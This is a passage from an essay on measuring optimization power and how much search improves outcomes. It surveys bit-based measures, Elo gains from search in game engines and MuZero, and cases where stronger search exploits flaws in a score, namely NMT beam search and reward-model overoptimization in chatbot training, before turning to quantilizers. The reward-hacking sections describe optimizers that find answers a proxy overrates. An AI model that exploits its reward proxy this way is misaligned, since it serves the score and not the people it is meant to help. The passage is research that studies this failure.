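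| Count for best-of-10, in bits | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| KL divergence, over candidates | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| KL divergence, over true values | 2.02 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected optimization power, by true value | 4.23 | 2.6 | 1.44 |

The top two rows measure how strongly the search selects among candidates, and the bottom two measure how much that selection improves the result. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* relies on the data-processing inequality, which guarantees that the divergence over true values can't exceed the divergence over candidates and their scores. KL divergence over candidates is still useful for studying proxy objectives because it doesn't assume that the score is good, and researchers often plot the results of experiments with learned scoring models against it. But someone who reads it as a measure of improvement will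 overrate a search with a bad score.

### Bits in training and bits at run time

Hubinger and colleagues measure search in bits, counting one bit for each halving of the search space. They use this measure to ask how much search a training process would favour, and they hypothesize that any guaranteed level of performance requires a minimum number of bits.

They argue that after some number of halvings, the optimizer is left with a set of policies it can't tell apart, so it can guarantee a level of performance only if every policy in that set reaches it. If one policy in 1,024 is good enough, the set can contain at most 1/1,024 of the original space, which takes at least ten halvings. They say the same argument works for a guaranteed average. It doesn't rule out reaching the level by luck, since a single random draw could pick a good policy.

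The minimum doesn't determine whether the halving happens during training or when the network runs. Training can supply all ten bits through amortized computation, by selecting a finely tuned set of heuristics, or it can supply fewer and produce a network that supplies the rest through search, by selecting among actions when it runs.

To see which split training would favour, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment with N different kinds of task, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A learned algorithm that applies x bits at run time takes f(x) of those bits to find. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning its behaviour, and training has to spread them over N kinds of task. The search can apply all x of its bits to whichever task comes up. The total for each task is therefore

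(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

The paper doesn't specify f. If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 5x², for example, the total is largest at x = N/10.

| Kinds of task, N | Favoured search, x | Bits per task from tuning | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
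| 100 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The search adds almost nothing with 20 kinds of task but supplies two thirds of the total with 100. The favoured strength rises smoothly with the number of kinds, N, until N reaches about 141. At that point, finding the search takes up the whole training budget and x can't rise above 14.1.

The smooth rise depends on the shape of f. Suppose that any search takes 300 bits to set up, so that f(x) = 300 + 5x² for a network that searches and 0 for one that doesn't. The best choice is then no search for up to 77 kinds of task, but 7.8 bits of search for 78. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this set-up requirement. A large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. So their model is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden increase in search.

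They call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It treats a bit from training as interchangeable with a bit at run time, and it assumes that finding an x-bit search takes the same effort however varied the environment is. In practice, limited computing power at run time would also cap x, and they expect a penalty on running time to shift more of the work back to training. N is also vague, because an environment can have the same broad features everywhere but completely different details. The model gives a reason for search to become more attractive as tasks become more varied, but it can't be used to predict how many bits of search a real network contains.

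### Improbable compared with what?

Every count except log₂ n needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result greatly. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, only one of them wins, and an engine finds it. If the baseline is a player who moves at random, finding the winning move is worth log₂(30) = 4.9 bits. If the baseline is a club player who would find it half the time, it is worth 1 bit. If the baseline is the engine's own network, which would play it 90% of the time without searching, it is worth 0.15 bits.

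The last of these baselines is the right one for search strength because it compares the system with and without search. Engineers can get this baseline for AlphaZero by turning off its tree search, but they can't simply turn off a search that a network learned during training.

People also change baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, although a chimpanzee might never find it. He thinks people say that machines have made no progress towards intelligence partly because they start counting at the level of an ordinary human.

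Abram Demski, who drew the distinction between selection and control, finds the baseline artificial for another reason. He discusses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. Arrival is very improbable against a baseline of random turns, but Yudkowsky doesn't believe the turns are random. He expects to reach the airport whichever way his friend turns.

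To construct the baseline, Demski has to forget that the driver is competent but keep everything else he knows. He suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need a way to detect agents. He therefore sees the measure as a check to run on an agent one has already found, not as a way to find one.

A related worry came up in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If improbability means surprise, then an optimizer seems to have no power when the observer understands it perfectly, because its results never surprise them. Alex Altair, a researcher who has written several drafts on the theory of optimization, replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, whatever the observer actually believes. That answers the worry about knowledge, but not the objection from another commenter, who argued that finding the right default distribution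 is practically the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of the information the measure was supposed to provide.

The number of bits also depends on how the outcomes are divided up. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. If the printer can print any number of up to ten digits, and we treat them all as equally likely, the program scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the same output scores 66 bits. An early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space.

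Using probabilities instead of counting outcomes helps with part of this. Splitting "loses the game" into a hundred kinds of loss changes the number of outcomes but not the probability of losing. But someone still has to supply the probabilities.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests taking the outcome probabilities from a reference agent, such as one that does nothing, and measuring other agents against it. This requires choosing when to measure. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate scores badly after one ply and perfectly at the end. The essay finds no natural time to measure that works for every system.

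### Difficulty and resources

A result can be improbable without being hard to produce. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a commenter compares two problems. In one, a program is given numbers x and z and must find a y such that x + y = z. In the other, it is given a logical formula and must find values for the variables that make it true. The problems can be chosen so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, say one in 2³⁰⁰. Both solutions then count as 300 bits, although subtraction solves the first problem and nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of the second.

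Yudkowsky accepts that his measure doesn't capture difficulty. In 2008 he replied to a similar comment that difficulty depends on the searcher, since a problem that is trivial for one mind can defeat another, and that he only wanted to measure the size of the target. This limits what bits can show about internal search, because a system may score 300 bits by running an enormous search or by using a simple rule that makes search unnecessary.

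An outcome can also be improbable without being much better than the alternatives. Armstrong imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he argues that such an AI is nothing to fear. A commenter replied that the small gain is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions already score at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit of search is enough to reach that score, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is right, but it supports Armstrong's practical point. To know what a search can bring about, we also have to know how much the extra bits improve the result on that task.

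A measure of search strength may also need to account for the time and computing power used. A commenter on Yudkowsky's September essay observed that without limits on either, the best "optimizer" is usually one that checks every possibility. Armstrong argued in his own thread that the measure already includes resources, because a system that runs out of time before it finds anything achieves nothing. His opponent pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it. They came close to agreeing that the measure is well defined for a particular system with given hardware and a given amount of time, but not for an algorithm on its own.

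Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he described intelligence as efficient optimization. This division works poorly for best-of-n. By the log₂ n count, a search over ten candidates yields 0.33 bits per candidate and a search over a thousand yields 0.01, so the longer search looks 33 times less efficient even though it uses the same method. Under random sampling, each additional bit requires doubling the number of candidates, so the ratio of bits to computation mostly reflects how long the search ran.

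METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, describes two comparisons that avoid the ratio. One can compare scores at a fixed expenditure, or compare how much each system must spend to reach a target score. The second gives a finite number only for systems that can reach the target. A common shortcut is to give every model a budget large enough that its score stops rising, but METR notes that this isn't well defined if the score never levels off.

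### Rank and size of gain

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Suppose three outcomes have values of 0, 3 and 4, and the baseline gives each a probability of one third. Getting 4 counts as log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits, getting 3 counts as log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits, and getting 0 counts as 0 bits.

| Choice | Expected value | Expected optimization power |
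|---|---|---|
| A sure 3 | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| A coin flip between 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.79 bits |
| The baseline itself | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |

The sure 3 has the highest expected value but the fewest bits, fewer even than doing nothing. The coin flip has the most bits, although it is worse than doing nothing.

MacDermott and co-authors tried to fix this by measuring value upwards from the worst outcome and asking what share of the baseline's expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Under this rule, getting 4 counts as 0.81 bits. They rejected the rule because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome never happens. They wrote that adding such an outcome could make the number as low as one liked, but in this example, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises it to 1.58 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original figure.

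John Wentworth proposed a way to turn values into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected value is the same as minimizing a quantity in bits. This works, but each unit of value becomes one bit, so recording the same preferences on a scale ten times as large also multiplies the number of bits by ten.

### Six requirements

In a sequel three months later, MacDermott and his co-authors listed the properties they wanted a measure to have. The measure compares a baseline distribution p with the distribution q that an action produces, using a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome.

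1. Small changes in p, q or u make only small changes in the measure.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
4. If expected utility is the same under q as under p, the measure is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher measure.
6. The measure of a mixture of two distributions is the matching average of their measures.

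The second and third requirements are included because, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, adding a constant to all utilities or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The sixth lets us assign bits to single outcomes and then average them, as in information theory.

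They proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it has the form

(expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / scale,

where the scale can depend on p and u but not on q. The sixth requirement forces the measure to be an average of some number attached to each outcome. By the fifth, those numbers rank every gamble in the same order as u does, and a standard theorem says that they must then be u itself, stretched and shifted. The fourth fixes the shift.

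So any measure that meets the six requirements is the gain in expected utility, expressed in a chosen unit. The proof doesn't rule out that a cleverly chosen scale could be useful, and the authors call it only moderately strong evidence against their project. Still, someone who wants to count in bits and also wants larger gains to count for more will have to give something up.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, suggested dropping the sixth requirement. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as well as the action did. This is the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as q's. If the action made things worse, the measure is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

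For the sure 3 in the example above, the nearest distribution with an average of 3 gives the outcomes 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The sure 3 scores that distribution's distance from the baseline, which is 0.14 bits. The coin flip scores about −0.02 bits. Both scores now have the right sign, and the other five requirements also hold.

Garrabrant's measure no longer gives each outcome a meaningful number of bits, so the bits for an uncertain action are not the average of the bits for its possible results. It also gives an infinite score to any action that guarantees the best outcome, if the baseline leaves any chance of missing it. In the example, an action that guarantees a 4 would score infinitely many bits, compared with 1.58 by Yudkowsky's count. This makes the measure awkward for comparing two searches that both solve a task every time.

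Altair disagreed with the starting point. In his replies under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering, so it doesn't need a utility function. An agent does need one, because it has to choose between actions with uncertain results. His example of optimization was gradient descent, which just follows the slope downwards. He added that he had worked only with systems without randomness.

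*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* explains why that restriction matters. It considers one agent that gets the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability, and another that gets the second-best or the fourth-best. The essay argues that a ranking alone can't provide the expected values needed to compare agents in general. We can convert ranks into bits and average those, but then the bits are acting as utilities. Altair's view describes well what optimization is, but most searches of interest face some uncertainty, so we still need to say how much each gain is worth.

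### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) treat optimization power as an adjustable parameter, k. They define an optimizer as any rule that takes a baseline distribution, a target function g and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the baseline is unchanged. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls. As k grows without limit, the expected value approaches the highest possible value of g, and nearly all the probability moves to outcomes where g is close to that value.

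One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by e^(k × g), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If g takes the values 0, 3 and 4 with equal baseline probabilities, setting k = 1 changes the probabilities to about 1%, 27% and 72%. The expected value of g rises from 2.33 to 3.68, and the KL divergence from the baseline is 0.65 bits.

The same value of k can mean different things for different optimizers. Doubling every value of g has the same effect as doubling k, and the definition allows an optimizer to jump straight to the best outcome as soon as k is above zero. This suits Cross and colleagues, who study what happens in the limit, but it makes k a poor scale for comparing real systems.

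*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also uses an adjustable parameter, λ, but with a different baseline. λ controls how far an agent's behaviour can move from a uniform mix of the best policies available to an agent that has no information about the objective. This baseline is already competent, so λ measures departures from sensible default behaviour rather than from random action.

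For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a score on which 0 is the performance of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the performance the model could reach with full use of its capabilities. This is close to the form the six requirements allow, a gain over a baseline divided by a scale. But the score measures how fully a model applies its abilities to a goal, so a weak model that uses all its abilities scores 1, and a strong search can score lower than a weak one.

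*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes attempts to infer goals from behaviour alone. If a mouse has no way of reaching any cheese, wandering at random looks the same as trying to get it. Any count of bits based on results has the same problem, because a score of zero may come from a system that isn't searching, one that searches badly, or one whose choices make no difference in its situation.

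Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. But someone has to specify the reward from outside, which is another arbitrary choice. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) proposes a replacement meant to avoid that choice.

*Domain-limited optimization*, a page by Cross and colleagues' research group, Dovetail, separates the range of things a system optimizes from how hard it optimizes them. A system can be arbitrarily powerful along a few dimensions of the world and have no effect on the rest. A chess engine and a general planner might both score 50 bits on their own tasks, but the scores alone wouldn't show that the engine can only move chess pieces.

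## How much does more search improve the outcome, and when does it make it worse?

A search can use many bits and improve the result very little, so it also helps to measure the improvement directly. Researchers can run a system on the same tasks with and without search and take the difference in results. If they can vary the amount of search, they can also calculate the gain per doubling, which is how much performance rises each time the number of simulations or candidates doubles.

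In games, playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will beat the other. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that only the gaps are meaningful. A rating from one pool of players therefore doesn't translate directly into another.

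### Switching the search off

Search raises AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points. Its network alone rates 3,055, as mentioned earlier, while DeepMind's 2017 paper on the program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the full system at 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, though that is an extrapolation nobody could check by playing.

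In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. The players included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Both have a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning.

| Tournament Elo | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
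|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero's search adds 693 points over a baseline that uses only its policy network, but 478 over one that uses only its value network. A player using the value network scores the position after each legal move and chooses the best move, which is already a one-ply search. The policy network is therefore closer to a no-search baseline.

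Search can also add less when the network alone already scores close to the maximum. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, AlphaZero solved 56.1% with its policy network alone and 95.6% with search. Leela's value network alone solved 95.9%, so search could add at most 4.1 percentage points, and it added 3.7.

### Twice as much search

Jones studied the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, he then varied the size of the search that saved copies of some networks used when playing, from 1 node (one position in the tree) to 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses these results, notes that training always used a 64-node search, so any difference between the points on a curve comes from search during play.

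Strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Training and search could also replace each other. With ten times as much computation in training, a system could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single node. Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than training. On reflection, he thought the important difference was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play over all of them.

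In the steep part of the training curve, ten times the training computation adds about 500 Elo points. Given the exchange rate between training and search, each doubling of search during play would add very roughly 130 points, though Jones doesn't report that figure.

Jones reports that in Hex, a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time, and he compares this with a simple game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2n numbers and the other draws n, each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2/3, a lead of 120 Elo points per doubling. This game is a contest between two best-of-n searches with perfect scores, so if we measure search in bits as log₂ n, each extra bit adds 120 Elo points here. Jones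 treats the match between this game and Hex as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

The measured gain from search is smaller in chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on text records of board games. Given a position, the model can list the legal moves, estimate the value of each and write out the resulting position. A separate program used the model's answers to run a Monte-Carlo tree search, with no chess engine to supply the rules. The researchers call this external search.

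| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | |
| 100 | 2,988 | |
| 250 | 3,088 | 76 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 52 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling raised the program's rating by 51 points on average, enough to score about 57% against the same program with half the search. The gains vary too much to show whether they shrink as search increases. The ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues tied them to ratings from fast games, which their program is too slow to play.

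The first 100 simulations added 65 points in chess, 171 in Hex and 244 in Connect Four. Part of that difference may arise because the version without search used a cruder way of reading move values from the model in Hex and Connect Four than in chess. In chess, switching to the cruder method alone lowered the result by about 50 points.

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of the model to do the search itself by writing out a tree of moves and replies as text before choosing. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth, and the model produced the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one position, its first choice was wrong, but after writing out three candidates and looking one step further along each, it switched to the only winning move. It played better as the trees grew, up to the largest size tested, which was four moves wide and two deep. The researchers trained it on search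 trees built with Stockfish's evaluations, so the result shows that a language model can learn search from examples, but not that it would develop search without them.

### How much planning MuZero needs

These programs use search in training as well as in play. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns its own model of each game instead of receiving the rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which search produces better training targets, and training then improves later searches.

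In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero's uses of search separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In some versions of MuZero, the full search set the targets that the network learned from. In others, it chose the actions during training or during the final test. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

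| Where the system used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Setting training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit from search came during training. Search in the final test added a little under 10 points at the median, and only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, depended strongly on it.

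The search also didn't have to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited it to one, two, three or five steps during training and then tested the network without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Even in Go and Sokoban, where they had expected depth to matter most, two steps were enough for reasonable performance. Deeper search helped overall in four tasks, including those two, and hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man.

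The number of simulations affects both the breadth and depth of search. More simulations in training helped overall, but too many made the results worse in several tasks. Networks trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move also scored a median of 4.7 points lower when tested with 625. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model build up over longer plans. Yet replacing that model with an accurate simulator raised scores by only about 2 points over the usual set-up, which suggests that the model's errors weren't the main limit.

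### Search that has already happened

MuZero's results also show that switching off search only in the final test underestimates its contribution. Doing so lowers the score by about 10 points, but a version that never had the full search, even in training, scores 53 points below the full system. The other 43 points come from searches run during training, whose results remain stored in the network when search is switched off.

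AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, so its rating of 3,055 without lookahead is partly due to search during training. The gap of 2,130 points is a fair measure of what search adds to a network already trained this way, but it understates how much search contributed to the full system's moves.

The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained is the extreme case. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The transformer, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these values. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the highest, without looking at any of the opponent's replies.

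In the tournament the network was rated 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training values. On the website Lichess it reached 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Memorization can't explain these ratings, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. A smaller network with 9 million parameters, trained on the same values, was rated 2,025, so the amount of the search a network can store depends on its size.

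The network played without search, with one exception. When it predicted an almost certain win for each of its top five moves, it sometimes switched between winning plans and never finished the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among those moves if it also evaluated them as winning. This affects only positions that are already won, but it probably raises the ratings a little.

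An on-off comparison can also exaggerate how much a system needs search, even while it understates how much search shaped the network. Ruoss and colleagues point out that the engines' networks sacrifice some accuracy for speed because a search will follow. With the search turned off, such a network may play worse than one designed to play without search.

Comparing a system with search on and off is still the right way to measure search strength, but it doesn't measure how strongly optimization has shaped the system's behaviour. A network that doesn't search may still play moves that took years of computing time to find.

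### When the search finds the errors in the score

So far, more search has mostly improved play, though too much search sometimes made MuZero play worse. Hamrick and colleagues found a much worse failure when they replaced Monte-Carlo tree search with breadth-first search. Monte-Carlo tree search uses the policy network's suggestions to decide where to look, while breadth-first search examines every option at one step before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when an accurate simulator replaced the learned model.

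Sokoban has five possible actions, so with five simulations, breadth-first search can score every action and choose the highest. This did much worse than following the policy network without search, probably because the value network had learned mostly from situations that the policy leads to, and its estimates for unusual actions were unreliable. A search that considers every action has more chances to find one whose value the network greatly overestimates.

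An even odder example comes from the neural machine translation systems of the late 2010s, which gave every possible output a probability and looked for the most probable one. They built each translation word by word and kept only the few best partial translations at each step, a method called beam search. The number kept, called the beam size, sets the breadth of the search. It was natural to assume that a better search would give better translations.

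Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this with a search that always finds the highest-scoring output. Each extra word can only lower a translation's probability, so once the search has a complete translation, it can drop every partial one that already scores lower. The search was too slow for everyday use, but it showed that beam search had missed the highest-scoring output for more than half of the sentences. Often, the highest-scoring output was an empty translation.

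For example, if a good translation has 20 words and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model also gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty output scores higher. A narrow beam usually avoids the empty output because stopping at once is much less likely than any sensible first word, so the search drops it before the probabilities of the longer translations fall below 0.001.

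So the weak search was protecting users from flaws in the score. Better search can make translations worse even when it is far from exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that one English–German system did best with a beam size of 10, as judged by overlap with human translations. With wider beams, its translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers need to separate search errors from model errors, because an imperfect search can hide serious flaws in the model.

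### Reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from chatbot training. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then look for answers that the reward model scores highly, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers directly. In both cases, the score is a proxy objective for what people want.

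Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far one can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Having people check every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

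The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting point counts as zero. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

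For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach by the KL formula for best-of-n. Halving β doubles the peak's height and moves it to 25 nats. Reaching it would take about 200 billion candidates, so in practice nobody would see the decline.

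Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve using results from up to 1,000 candidates, and its prediction held when they tested it with 60,000. That is better evidence than a good fit to old data. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although its effect on the constants was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy hardly did better than guessing. Enlarging the chatbot from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked, though the larger chatbot gained less.

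Reinforcement learning had a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n at the same gain, and at the same decline. Much of the change it makes to a chatbot's answers has no effect on the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare optimization by different methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

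One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, it picked a rambling answer about potholes, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. The pothole answer also shows that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment measures the gap between two reward models but doesn't measure any further gap between the gold model and people.

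### What the peak depends on

An inaccurate score doesn't always make the outcome peak and then fall as search increases. In the earlier bell-curve example, the noise in a score with correlation r reduced the benefit of search, but extra candidates always helped.

The outcome gets worse only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better. This may be true of the answers in that data, but a strong search will find answers far longer than any of them, for which it is false. They think errors of this type cause most of the decline they observed.

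A simple model shows how such errors determine when more search starts to make the outcome worse. The true values of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores these answers perfectly. A few other answers exploit a flaw in the proxy, so it ranks them above all ordinary answers, though their true value is −5. Best-of-n picks one of these few answers whenever its candidates include any.

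| Candidates | Mean true value, 1 exploit in 1,000 answers | Mean true value, 1 exploit in 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | −1.97 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | −5.00 | 3.01 |

The search is equally strong in both columns, but with 1,000 candidates the outcome is seriously worse in one and close to its best in the other. The peak at 100 candidates therefore reflects how often the score is badly wrong and how bad the exploits are, rather than search strength alone. In the experiments with reward models, a better proxy also moves the peak while the search method stays the same.

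This also means developers can move the peak by correcting the score as they go. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of pausing reinforcement learning k times, at equal distances, to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. They didn't test this, and the formula must fail at some point, because it implies that the score can rise without limit as updates become more frequent.

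### Newer results

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later work has found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied training methods that learn from people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and measured the quality of answers by GPT-4's judgment. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. So removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem, because the comparisons contain limited information about what people want.

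Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of comparison data can support. In their theoretical model, the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant, and the developer has M comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most K nats, the average improvement can be no more than

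σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

This formula has two limits. The limit with K holds however good the data are, because a small change in the distribution of answers can bring only a small improvement. The limit with M comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data don't help rank the rest. At best, then, the developer is picking the best of about 2pM answers, and the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

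With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, for example, the data limit is 6.4 nats, and the improvement can't exceed 3.6σ. Ten times as much data raises that ceiling to only 4.2σ, and increasing K beyond the data limit doesn't raise it. The formula implies that results can't keep improving past that point, but not that they will get worse. They get worse only if the proxy is wrong about the answers it hasn't learned to judge.

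Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates for each prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score each proxy could reach closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but a curve in which the gain grows with ln M instead of its square root explained 99.0%, so those results barely distinguish the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. In every case, the experiment ruled out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. That finding is more useful to a developer deciding how much data to collect.

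The same relationship held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a method that raises the probability of each answer according to its proxy score, like the Boltzmann optimizer described earlier. It also held, a little less closely, when they added enough noise to change a third of the comparisons. But as in the older study, a reward model supplied the true values, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

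### Limiting how hard a search selects

If nobody knows where the score goes wrong, one option is to select less strongly. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as what a competent person might do. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its baseline probability.

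This rule makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, whatever errors the score contains. If one baseline action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a disastrous action at most once in ten thousand decisions on average. An ordinary maximizer might choose one every time if the score ranks it first.

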